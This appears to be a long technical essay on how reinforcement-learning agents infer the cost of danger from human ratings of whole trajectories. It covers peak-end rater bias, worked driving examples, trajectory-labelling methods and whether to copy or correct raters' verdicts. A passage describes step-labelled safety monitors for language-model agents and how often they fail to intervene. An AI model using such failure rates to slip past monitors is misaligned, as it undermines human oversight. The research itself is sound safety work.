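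Even if the learned rewards are correct, an agent may give too much weight to a single intense moment. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found this in learners that use eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the trace lets the agent update its estimates for those earlier states too. A setting called λ controls how far back the update reaches, from 0 (only the current state) to 1 (the whole run).

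In one test, a simulated agent could take either of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step, while the peaked path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others. With later rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. But when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, a small neural network rated the peaked path higher.

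Veselý and colleagues explain that one large surprise changes the network's shared weights more than many small ones, and that the basic training method doesn't dampen this effect. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, which divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. Adam, a very common training method, scales updates in a similar way, so many current systems may avoid the problem.

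The peak in this test was also pleasant. If large penalties have the same effect, an agent would be too cautious about a single danger even when the penalty is the right size. Veselý and colleagues suggest that the human peak-end rule could have a similar cause, but one small simulation can't establish that.

### The price of a dangerous step

A ten-step example shows how much the wrong rule can distort an agent's estimate of how bad brief danger is. The rater values a fast step at 1, a slow step at 0 and a dangerous step at −8. To the rater, a dangerous step is therefore worthwhile only if it gains more than 8 fast steps.

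The example assumes that raters score each clip and that the learner is given the exact difference between any two scores. The learner fits these differences with a sum of step values. Each type of step has one value, whatever else happens in the clip, and a slow step's value is set to zero. The agent then maximises the sum of the learned values.

Suppose the rater adds up rewards. A clip of ten fast steps scores 10 and a clip of ten slow steps scores 0, so the learner values a fast step at 1. One dangerous step in an otherwise slow clip lowers the score by 8, and eight dangerous steps lower it by 64. In both cases, the learner correctly infers that one dangerous step cancels out the value of 8 fast steps.

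Now suppose the rater gives equal weight to the most intense step and the last one. Ten fast steps score 1 and ten slow steps score 0, so each fast step seems to be worth 0.1. One dangerous step in the middle of a slow clip gives a score of (−8 + 0) / 2 = −4, so the learner infers that it takes 40 fast steps to offset it. Eight dangerous steps in the middle also score −4. The learner divides the 4 points among the eight steps, so each seems to subtract 0.5 points, which 5 fast steps would offset. If the clip ends on a single dangerous step, that step is both the most intense and the last, so the score is −8 and it would take 80 fast steps to offset it.

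The table compares these penalties with those from other rules. The "recent steps" rater uses the weights from *B-Pref*. The "mostly average" rater gives 60% of the weight to the average, 30% to the worst step and 10% to the last. An earlier example used the same mixture to show how one close pass can change a verdict. The last rater ignores any danger that causes no harm. All penalties are measured in fast steps, and the rest of each clip is slow.

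| Rater | One dangerous step, fifth in the clip | Eight dangerous steps, second to ninth | One dangerous step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or averages | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Favours recent steps | 7.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Mostly average | 28.8 | 7.8 | 36.8 |
| Peak and end | 40 | 5 | 80 |
| Ignores harmless danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These learned penalties can make an agent too timid or too reckless. Suppose a shortcut contains one dangerous step and gains 20 fast steps. It is worth taking, because 20 − 8 = 12. An agent trained on clips with a single dangerous step, scored by peak and end, refuses the shortcut because it estimates the penalty at 40. Another route contains eight dangerous steps and gains 50 fast steps. The true penalty is 8 × 8 = 64, so the agent should refuse. An agent trained on the clips with eight dangerous steps estimates the penalty at 8 × 5 = 40 and accepts.

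The penalty for a dangerous step is right only when a clip contains exactly five dangerous steps in the middle. Measured in fast steps, the penalty also depends on clip length. Ten fast steps and twenty fast steps both score 1 under the peak-end rule, so in a twenty-step clip each fast step seems to be worth only 0.05. It then takes 80 fast steps instead of 40 to offset one dangerous step in the middle. If a designer doubled the length of clips to give raters more context, this penalty would also double.

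If the data contain clips with different numbers of dangerous steps, the learned penalty per dangerous step is a compromise between them. Least squares gives a clip with eight dangerous steps 64 times the weight of a clip with one. If the two are equally common, the penalty is equivalent to 5.5 fast steps. If there are 99 clips with one dangerous step for every clip with eight, it is equivalent to about 26. A few long stretches of danger can therefore greatly reduce the penalty for a single dangerous step.

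A bias towards recent steps is less harmful than a peak-end bias because its errors can average out. If single dangerous steps occur equally often at each of the ten positions, the penalty the agent learns from the "recent steps" rater averages exactly 8, compared with 44 from the peak-end rater.

Tracking danger as a separate cost doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the designer limits the total cost of a run to 4 points. An agent trained on clips with one dangerous step learns to count each such step as 4 points, so it may take one per run, while an agent trained on clips with eight learns to count each as 0.5 points and may take eight.

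### Avoidable danger, inherited danger and lucky escapes

If a rater judges by regret, the penalty the learner infers for danger depends on whether the agent could have avoided it. If the car could have driven fast and safely at every step, a fast step has a regret of 0, a slow one 1 and a dangerous one 9. A dangerous step then has 8 more regret than a slow one, and a fast step has 1 less, so the learner infers the correct penalty.

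Suppose a clip begins when the car is already squeezed between a parked van and an oncoming lorry, and every action leads through the dangerous step. The rater doesn't fault the car because it has no better option. A learner that accounts for this is right to give the step no penalty, because the penalty belongs to an earlier decision. But a reward model that registers only the distance to the van can't separate danger inherited from before the clip from danger the car could have avoided. If half the dangerous steps in the data are inherited, the average regret of a dangerous step is 4.5, only 3.5 more than that of a slow step. The penalty falls from 8 fast steps to 3.5, so the agent will accept a dangerous step that gains only 5 fast steps.

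Short clips make this more likely, because more of them begin after the decision that caused the danger. A regret rater also finds no fault with a risk that was worth taking, such as the dangerous step that gains 20 fast steps. This can further reduce the learned penalty for danger if the reward model doesn't account for what the risk gained.

A rater who judges only by outcomes gives no penalty for a near miss, so the learner has to infer the penalty for danger from clips that end in harm. Suppose one dangerous step in 100 causes a crash, and a crash scores −800. The correct average penalty for a dangerous step is then 8, which the learner can find with enough scored clips. But with only 100 dangerous clips, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a crash. If the rating scale stops at −10, the learner would find an average penalty of only 0.1, even with unlimited clips.

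Choices between clips provide even less information. If this rater chooses at random between a slow clip and a near miss but always rejects a crash, the slow clip wins 50.5% of the time. Under the logistic formula, that is a reward difference of only 0.02. If the rater otherwise adds up rewards, the penalty for a dangerous step is about a fiftieth of the reward for a fast step. The agent might still learn to be careful by crashing in training, but only if the reward model penalizes the crash itself heavily enough and the agent crashes often enough to learn how likely crashes are.

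### One price from many raters

Real datasets usually combine judgments from many people, and the learner fits a single penalty to all of them. The table shows the penalty it learns for one dangerous step in the middle of a clip when some raters judge the clip by its peak and ending and the rest add up its rewards. The learner fits either the raters' average scores or the share of raters who choose each clip.

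| Share of peak-end raters | Price from average scores | Price from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 fast steps | 17 fast steps |
| 50% | 10.9 fast steps | 25 fast steps |
| 90% | 23 fast steps | 36 fast steps |

The agent learns a different penalty for danger depending on whether the same group of people score clips or choose between them. Raters who add up rewards score the all-fast clip 10 points above the all-slow clip, while peak-end raters score it only 1 point above, so the first group has more influence on the average score. When raters choose between clips, each has one vote regardless of how strong the preference is, so the peak-end raters have more influence than they do on the average score.

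Random mistakes in the ratings also change how many fast steps the learner treats as making up for brief danger. If a tenth of all answers are random and the learner doesn't allow for this, the number falls from 40 to 30 with peak-end raters and rises from 8 to 10 with raters who add up rewards. Random answers limit how often any clip can win, which shrinks the largest differences most. For peak-end raters, the largest difference is the one caused by danger, while for raters who add up rewards it is the one between fast and slow driving.

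The amount of data each rater supplies also affects the learned reward. Lin and Brown simulated users who agreed about safety but wanted different things from the agent, such as a high or low speed. When the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued the speed the majority wanted. Lin and Brown also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. If the same is true when raters differ in how they combine moments into a rating, one labeller who works ten times as fast as everyone else could largely determine how heavily the learned reward penalises danger.

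## Methods for finding the dangerous moment inside a rated trajectory

The learner in the ten-step example misjudged danger because it received one rating for all ten moments, with no indication of how much each contributed. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by telling raters which rule to follow, by having the learner infer which moments affected the rating, or by asking raters about single moments.

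### When one unsafe step makes a clip unsafe

Under the labelling rule of Chirra and colleagues, a clip is safe only if every step in it is safe, so

P(clip is safe) = p(step 1) × p(step 2) × … × p(step L)

where p is the learner's estimate that a step is safe. A learner could try to fit this formula directly, but the product shrinks towards zero in long clips. If each step is 99% likely to be safe, a ten-step clip has a 90% chance of being safe and a 1,000-step run has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the training signal either vanished or exploded.

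They use a cruder procedure instead. The learner copies the clip's label to every step in the clip, then trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. Many of the copied labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe clip are harmless. The best estimate for a given kind of step is then

p(step) = appearances in safe clips / all appearances

and the learned cost is 1 for any step with an estimate below one half, and 0 for the rest.

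Suppose the data contain 500 steps of fast driving, 300 in safe clips and 200 in clips with a close pass. Fast driving gets an estimate of 0.6, so its penalty is 0. A close pass never appears in a safe clip, so its estimate is 0 and its penalty is 1. If only 200 of the 500 fast steps came from safe clips, fast driving would get an estimate of 0.4, and the learner would classify it as dangerous too.

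As long as raters follow the instruction, all errors are therefore false alarms. An agent that stays within its limit according to the learned cost also stays within the true limit, though it may be too cautious. Only labels on single steps guarantee no false alarms.

In a longer clip, a safe step is more likely to appear alongside a dangerous one and be labeled unsafe. If 1% of steps are close passes, scattered at random, a safe step in a ten-step clip has about a 9% chance of sharing the clip with a close pass. In clips of 70 steps or more, the chance exceeds 50%, and the learner counts all driving as dangerous. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in three simulated driving tasks because an untrained agent drove so badly that raters would have had to mark every long clip unsafe.

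They also tested the method on eleven simulated robot tasks. In seven of these, the robot had to stay inside an area or below a speed limit, and one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps was enough. About 650 to 4,200 labelled runs produced agents that mostly kept to the constraint. In seven of the eleven tasks, the average agent reached about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained on the true costs.

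In the other four tasks, the robot had to avoid small obstacles that it touched only briefly. When the researchers tried longer clips, which need fewer labels, in one of these tasks, false alarms became much more common and performance dropped sharply. They therefore labelled every step of 7,892 runs, each 1,000 steps long, for a total of about 7.9 million labels. A program supplied the labels in all of these experiments, but a person labelling one step a second would need about 2,200 hours.

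The method suits raters who judge a clip by its worst moment and ignore the ending. It fails if raters overlook the danger or forgive it. If only three raters in ten object to a close pass, raters will label about 70% of otherwise safe clips with a close pass as safe. The estimate for a close pass is then 0.7, so a close pass carries no penalty and the minority's objections have no effect.

False alarms can also persist, because an agent that avoids a harmless step collects no new labels for it. An agent that wrongly treats a step as safe keeps returning to it, which gives raters more chances to correct the mistake, but only if they notice the danger.

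### Assigning blame to each step

Low and colleagues' method, TraCeS, also multiplies one number per step, but it fits the product to the labels directly. Each number, or factor, is the share of the run's chance of acceptance that remains after the step. A factor of 1 means the step did no harm, and a factor near 0 means it almost certainly led to rejection. A neural network with a memory estimates the factors, so an action's factor can depend on what came before it. The cost of a step is −ln(factor), which turns the product into a sum that standard algorithms can limit.

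For example, suppose an ordinary step has a factor of 1 and a close pass has a factor of 0.1. A run with one close pass then has a 10% chance of acceptance and a cost of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the designer wants raters to accept 90% of runs, one run in nine could contain a close pass. But the limit on average cost is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which allows a close pass in only one run in 22, so the conversion to costs makes the agent more cautious than the designer intended.

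A safe step in a rejected run keeps a factor near 1 if similar steps are common in accepted runs, which is an advantage over copying the run's label to every step. For example, if close passes explain every rejection, fast driving can keep a factor near 1 even when most of it happened in rejected runs.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks. A program rejected a run once its total true cost exceeded 25, and the learner was given neither the costs nor the limit. Agents trained with TraCeS had an average cost below 25 in every task, while those trained with a simpler method that used the same information exceeded 25 in seven. The method of Chirra and colleagues, which was given the limit, exceeded it in one of the eight tasks where the researchers could run it. On a simulated two-legged walker, that method was much safer than TraCeS and better at the task, but it used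 about 15,200 labelled runs, compared with about 5,700 for TraCeS.

The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the true total crossed 25. This fairly describes the verdict of a rater who tolerates some danger and then rejects the run, but it concentrates the cost on the event that triggered the rejection. If a rater rejects a drive at the tenth close pass, the first nine may be assigned almost no cost.

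Finding that step also took more than one label per run. In tests with 1,000 labelled runs, the program reported every 20 steps whether the run had already broken the limit, giving up to 50 labels for a 1,000-step run. With 5,000 runs and only a final label on each, the agents exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, and their average cost in one of those two was 50.8.

In a small test, a person watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, the robot trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of its runs, compared with 50% for the method of Chirra and colleagues. Each figure averages only three training runs with widely varying results, so the difference could be due to chance. The person also only had to spot falls, which are much easier to see than near misses.

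TraCeS assumes that a run can never become acceptable again after a violation. Raters who forgive lucky escapes may break this assumption by rejecting a run during a near miss and accepting it afterwards. No set of factors between 0 and 1 can fit both answers, because their product can't rise as the run continues. Like choices between clips, the labels can't distinguish a scraped wing mirror from a dead pedestrian if raters always reject both.

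A designer can also train on whole-run labels without locating the dangerous moment. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort stored runs into desirable and undesirable and train the agent to produce the desirable kind. They score a run with the regret model, using the same link between advantages and action probabilities as contrastive preference learning. The method did well across 38 simulated tasks. But the undesirable runs include safe ones with low rewards as well as unsafe ones, so the agent learns to avoid both without distinguishing danger from poor performance. Training also discourages every action in an unsafe run to some degree, unless desirable runs contain it too.

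### Models of a rater with a memory

Bewley, who had warned that raters might follow the peak-end rule, also worked on *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, with Early and others. In multiple instance learning, a learner gets labels for bags of items but not for the items themselves. Here a run is the bag, its steps are the items, and the run's overall score is the label. The order of the steps matters, so the model adds a memory:

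score = r(s₁, a₁, h₁) + r(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … + r(s_L, a_L, h_L)

where h is a summary of the run so far that the network updates at every step. It can hold facts that the rater saw but the agent's sensors left out. It can also stand for the rater's state of mind, such as alarm that hasn't worn off.

A reward model with memory can express the peak-end rule as a sum of step rewards. Suppose the memory holds the worst step so far in the fast clip, where ordinary steps are worth 0.4 and a close pass at step five is worth −1.1. The model can then compute a peak-end rating after each step and use the change in that rating as the step's reward.

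| Step | Verdict so far | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 (close pass) | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| 7 to 10 | −0.35 | 0 |

The rewards add up to −0.35, the clip's peak-end score. A second close pass at step eight would lower the verdict by 0.75, and the next step would restore it, so the agent would lose nothing overall. An agent trained on an accurate model of the rater therefore learns that only the first close pass counts. The agent also needs the memory as an input, because otherwise it can't tell whether a close pass has already happened.

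Early and colleagues tested their models on five tasks in which rewards depended on earlier events. In one, a treasure was worth nothing unless the agent had first collected a key. In this task, a model without memory had about 20 times the error of their preferred model when predicting the scores of whole runs. On nearly every measure, the preferred model also did better than the model without memory did with perfect labels, until the researchers swapped at least 30% of the preferred model's labels.

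But a program supplied exact numerical scores, and none of the tasks involved danger. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers would be enough for the memory, which a designer working with real raters wouldn't know.

### Models that weight each moment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, work from ordinary comparisons made by people. They score a clip as

S(clip) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Lr_L

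where each reward r can depend on everything up to that step and each weight w can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both. The two scores then go into the usual logistic formula.

The network always produces weights that add up to 1, so the model can describe a rater who averages the moments, one who follows the peak-end rule, or anything in between. It therefore suits a designer who doesn't know how raters combine moments.

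Kim and colleagues compared their model with two that weight every step equally, one of which had a memory. They trained agents on stored runs, using rewards learned from the same human comparisons. The table gives the agents' average scores, which are success rates for the robot arms. For the other tasks, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Tasks | Equal weights | Equal weights and memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
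|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from one of four datasets, on which the equal-weight model scored 11.6 and Preference Transformer scored 84.5. On the other three, the scores differed by about 11 points or less. The models also used different kinds of network, so we can't tell from these results how much the weights themselves helped. The raters were the researchers, who knew the tasks well. They needed at most ten minutes to label most datasets and one to two hours for the rest.

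The learned weights seemed to pick out important moments. In clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights jumped when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped onto its back. A flip is a short, bad event in an otherwise ordinary run, so the jump there is an encouraging sign that the weights can pick out brief danger. But these are only example clips, and they don't test whether the weights match the moments that raters would name.

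Another difficulty is that the agent trains only on the rewards, not the weights. In the ten-step example, a peak-end rater scores a slow clip with one dangerous step in the middle at −4. A weight of 0.5 and a reward of −8 explain this score, and the agent then correctly learns that one dangerous step offsets 8 fast steps. But a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −40 explain it equally well, as do a weight of 1 and a reward of −4. Other clips narrow the possibilities, but the network may still divide the score incorrectly between weight and reward. The penalty the agent learns for danger may therefore be either more or less accurate than the one implied by the rater's judgments.

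Flexible models also can't learn about dangers missing from their data. A hundred comparisons include 200 clips, so a danger that occurs in one clip in 200 would appear about once.

Choosing which runs to show raters can help. Chirra and colleagues show them only runs with enough unfamiliar situations, and with about 1,950 runs this worked better than choosing 2,000 at random. Low and colleagues choose the runs for which their model's cost estimates are least certain. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, their agents stayed within the cost limit in all 12 tasks, but exceeded it in two when the runs were chosen at random. But if a model predicts with high confidence that close passes are harmless, choosing by uncertainty gives no reason to show them to raters.

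### Labels on single actions

If raters judge one action at a time, the learner doesn't have to know how they combine judgments of separate moments into one rating. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) ask whether an action is safe in a given situation, and try to ask as seldom as possible. Their learner starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. It takes only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe, and requests labels only for actions on which the rules disagree.

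Suppose every candidate rule says that passing a van closer than some distance is unsafe. The rater has called two metres safe and half a metre unsafe, so the learner needs to ask only about distances in between. If it can always ask about the middle of the remaining range, eight answers are enough to find the boundary to within a centimetre.

Raters can judge an action the agent hasn't performed, as long as the agent has reached a situation where the action is possible. This helps when danger is rare, because raters can condemn a close pass even if the agent has never made one. It should also prevent outcome bias, since raters see no outcome.

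Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and very probably ends up close to the best safe behaviour. They assume that the true safety rule is among the candidates, that the labels are correct, and that the agent already knows some safe way to behave, such as standing still. If a rater labels one dangerous action as safe, the learner discards the true rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

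The rater also has to know at which speed and distance the car can no longer stop, because each step towards the brick wall looks much like the one before. Single-action labels therefore suit raters who can judge what a decision will lead to, as the regret model assumes, but are a poor fit for raters who recognise danger only from a frightening picture.

### Marking the moment

A less demanding method is to have raters judge the whole clip and then mark its worst moment. In the first driving example, the mark would show that the step beside the van was to blame, not all ten steps. The learner could treat the mark as nine extra comparisons, in which the marked step is worse than each of the others.

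However, the worst moment may not be the one the agent needs to learn from. In a clip where the car hits the wall, raters would probably mark the crash, when it is too late to brake. Researchers who label the steps of language-model agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks, have had to decide which step to mark.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in a trajectory: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that breaks the rules, and the last at which someone could still prevent the harm. For the car, the last chance to prevent the harm is the third step towards the wall, which also accounts for most of the clip's regret. It may therefore be more useful to ask raters "When was the last chance to avoid this?" than "What was the worst moment?", although the first question requires more understanding from them.

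*Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels only the steps that directly carry out an attack, because marking every step of a harmful task would make it harder to decide when to intervene. It warns that the unmarked steps may still carry risk. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard. Where reliable labels don't already exist, a language model proposes the step, two people check it, and a further decision settles any disagreement. If the record doesn't clearly show where the danger began, the run keeps its overall label and gets no step label.

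People can do this work well, at least after training. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave three trained evaluators records of language-model agents that averaged 24 steps. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, the evaluators scored 91 for telling safe runs from unsafe ones and 90 for locating the risky steps. The best language models tested scored about 80 and 60. An answer counted as correct if it fell within three steps of the right one, which is generous for runs of this length. The researchers also discarded every run on which their annotators disagreed, so the remaining cases were probably easier than usual.

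Language models did worse still when Wang and colleagues cut the unsafe runs off just after the first risky action. The best score for recognising an unsafe run fell from 80 to 64. The mix of safe and unsafe runs had also changed, which may account for some of the drop, but the models may also have relied partly on what happened after the risky action. If so, they would struggle with near misses, where nothing bad follows.

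Real unsafe runs are too rare to supply enough step labels, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which builds artificial runs instead. Each has one unsafe action deliberately placed in it, and is matched with a run that is identical up to that point but continues safely. This also makes credit assignment easier, because nothing before the unsafe action can explain why one run is safe and the other isn't. For driving, a designer could simulate the same approach to a parked van twice and have the car steer wide in only one. But this method covers only dangers the designer has thought of.

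Detailed labels don't always help. Gu and colleagues trained a monitor to decide before each action whether an agent may continue. With one reward for the whole run, the monitor failed to intervene in time in 31.5% of unsafe runs. Rewarding each decision separately raised this rate to 34.8%. The rate fell only when they compared each decision with alternatives at the same point in the same run. It was then 26.4%, but the monitor also interrupted more of the safe runs.

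The monitor also needed to learn about harmless steps. When Gu and colleagues added explanations of why unsafe steps were unsafe, the share of safe runs that the monitor did not flag fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. It rose to 80.0% when they also added rules drawn from the monitor's false alarms. Raters who mark only dangerous moments would leave out the same information about harmless steps, so it may be worth also asking them to mark moments that look alarming but are safe, such as a car passing close to a van at walking pace.

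A language model labeled the steps for this monitor, which makes millions of labels affordable. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models still miss many risky steps that trained people find.

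## Whether to copy the rater's verdict or correct it

Suppose a designer has learned exactly how raters turn the moments of a clip into a verdict, and the raters follow the peak-end rule. The designer can copy the raters by training the agent to earn the verdicts they would give, or correct them by combining their reactions to single moments in a better way. The earlier calculations of the penalty for a dangerous step were based on the assumption that correcting is right, because they counted every departure from the sum as an error.

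In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. A household robot that copied his choices would have no preference either, and would keep handing him the toaster that shocks him.

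### The case for adding up the moments

Kahneman and colleagues ask what the total value of an episode should be, given how good or bad each moment was. They propose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part raises the total.

With a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks episodes in the same order as

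v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(x_L)

where x is how good or bad each moment was. The function v never falls as x rises, and it gives a neutral moment a value of zero. (The original uses continuous time, so the sum is an integral.) The order of the moments makes no difference.

The first two conditions alone imply that extra pain can't improve an episode. Adding a neutral minute to the end leaves the total unchanged, and making that minute painful can't raise it.

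The peak-end rule breaks this principle. If a clip ends on a dangerous step worth −8, that step is both the worst and the last, so the clip scores −8. If a milder danger worth −2 is then added at the end, the score improves to −5. Averaging can fail in the same way. A rater who went only by the worst moment would still give −8. That rater breaks only the third condition. If a clip contains two steps worth −8, making one of them safe should raise the total, but the rater's verdict stays at −8.

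A designer can choose the function v so that severe moments dominate the sum while every moment still counts. Suppose a close pass scores −8 on a slider and a rough lane change scores −1. If v cubes these scores, they become −512 and −1, so 512 rough lane changes equal one close pass.

The third condition is the most demanding, because it requires the value of one part not to depend on the others. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this is unreasonable for activities, because whether a hard walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether you played tennis that morning. They apply the condition to how each moment feels, which should already reflect any tiredness from the tennis. A reward for driving would likewise have to reflect that the brakes are hot from earlier use.

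They also restrict the argument to cases where someone has separately judged that experience is what matters. This is a serious restriction for agents, because a rater's alarm is only a sign of danger, whereas a patient's pain is itself what a doctor wants to reduce. An agent that minimised total alarm would overtake on blind bends, where the rater sees nothing frightening. The argument applies to agents only if the moment-by-moment ratings measure harm or risk.

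### The case for respecting the verdict

Some philosophers doubt that even a person's life is worth the sum of its moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares a life that goes from deprivation to success with one that goes from success to deprivation. He thinks most people would call the first life better, even though both contain the same amount of momentary well-being. He claims only that this preference is reasonable, which is enough for his argument because adding up the moments would make the two lives equally good. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) calls the idea that the order matters the "shape of a life hypothesis" and asks what could explain it.

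Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Winning an election after years of struggle makes the struggle worthwhile, while winning the lottery after the same years makes it unnecessary, even if both leave the person equally well off. On his account, timing alone matters little. He suspects that a politician offered ten good years, and told nothing else, wouldn't much mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties.

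A rater might have a similar reason to prefer a car that passes one van too closely and then gives every later van more room. The same moments in reverse order would show a careful driver becoming careless. The preference would then reflect what the driver has learned, and a designer who corrected it as an end effect would lose that information.

Irreversible harm is a different reason to respect the verdict. If a car kills someone, nine minutes of good driving don't make up for it, and a rater who lets that moment decide everything seems to be judging well. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, list the worst-case outcome in self-driving among the goals that an ordinary discounted sum can't express. Lin and Brown proved that a sum can also let one unsafe moment decide everything if the penalty is large enough for the length of the run, but raters who go by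 the worst moment don't need to scale a penalty this way.

### Which parts of a verdict about danger to keep

The weight raters give to the worst moment is the part of their verdict most worth copying, at least when that moment is a real and permanent harm. A near miss, though, matters because of the chance of harm. Suppose each close pass has a 1% chance of causing a fatal crash, independently of the others.

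| Close passes | Highest risk in any one pass | Sum of the risks | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |

Adding up the risk of each pass overstates the danger once there are dozens of passes, since the first fatal crash ends the drive. Counting only the worst pass understates it after far fewer passes. So the irreversibility of a harm is a reason to count every moment that could cause it, though it also seemed to favour judging by the worst moment. A designer can keep the raters' view of how terrible a crash is and still correct their neglect of repetition.

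Whether to correct raters' neglect of length is harder to judge. If a car will drive for a thousand hours whatever happens, its rate of close passes matters, and a rater who gives the same score to a five-minute clip with one close pass and a ten-minute clip with two has judged that rate correctly. Summing the passes would penalise the longer clip for its length. But for a single journey to a fixed destination, the drive with two close passes is more dangerous.

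The weight raters put on the ending is the part of their verdict with the weakest case for copying. Researchers usually decide where a clip stops, so the last frame has no special place in any story, and Velleman's example of the politician suggests that position alone shouldn't count for much. An ending can still show where the car is heading, but the regret and bootstrapped-return models already account for that.

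When an outcome is lucky, the verdict that raters endorse differs from the one that would make an agent safe. Most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication thought that outcomes should affect their judgment of a decision, so credit for luck is not simply a mistake they would take back. But an agent can't choose to be lucky, and crashes are usually too rare in the ratings for luck to average out. A designer therefore has good reason to correct the verdict by rating the decision separately from its outcome.

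### What it takes to train on a minimum

Copying a verdict that isn't a sum also changes how the agent has to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state by adding the next step's reward to the value of the state it leads to. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replace the addition with another operation, such as taking the minimum. With the minimum, the agent tries to make its worst step as good as possible. They prove that their method finds the best behaviour under certain conditions and test it on network routing, where the slowest link limits the whole route.

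The method can fail when chance is involved. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) give a two-step example in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. The first step gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The run's score is the lower of its two rewards, and the table shows the average score for each choice.

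| First reward | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

After a good first step, the agent should gamble. After a bad one, it should play safe, because the gamble can no longer raise the score and might lower it. An agent that follows this plan averages −0.15. But both rows describe the same situation, apart from a reward the agent has already received. An agent that doesn't remember that reward must treat them alike, and averages −0.5 if it always plays safe or −0.2 if it always gambles. Cui and Yu's update leads the agent to play safe, so the lack of memory explains only part of its poor result here.

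The remedy is to add the worst reward so far to what the agent observes. Nägele and colleagues then reward the agent for each change in the verdict, as in the earlier peak-end example, so standard learning algorithms work unchanged. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, use a similar memory to train agents on their highest reward, and prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values even when outcomes are partly random. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the maximum for tasks such as drug discovery, where only the best molecule counts. The maximum would be a very poor choice for judging danger, unless the numbers are costs and the agent tries to keep the highest one low. For the peak-end rule, the agent must remember two rewards, the worst and the latest.

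Nägele and colleagues trained a spacecraft to land on a simulated moon in random wind, penalising it for its top speed. It balanced landing well with keeping its top speed down better than a spacecraft penalised for its squared speed at every step. This is encouraging for designers who care about peak values, though the test measured top speed, which the first spacecraft had been trained to limit.

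Tang and colleagues offer a way to train on minimums, averages, ranges and other summaries without changing the states or rewards. But in the two-step example, no agent that ignores its past can average better than −0.2.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose choices depend on past rewards must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. A car would need a running measure of how dangerous its worst moment had been. They suggest substituting a learned reward model, which a designer who trains on human ratings already has. But such a model may give only the average reward across the possible outcomes. In their example, an agent trained on true rewards scores 4 every time. When it is given the model's averages instead, it scores only 2, although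 another plan would have guaranteed 3. The agent should therefore train with the same substitute it will use on the road.

*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training small language models to imitate large ones, avoids the extra memory by treating a single violation of a limit as the irreversible end of the run. This suits a fatal crash better than a near miss, after which the car drives on and still has to avoid other vehicles.

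Learning a non-additive verdict from whole-run ratings can also take far more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with their length if nothing restricts how the steps combine. Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent picks the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million runs, and the failures reveal very little about which choices were wrong.

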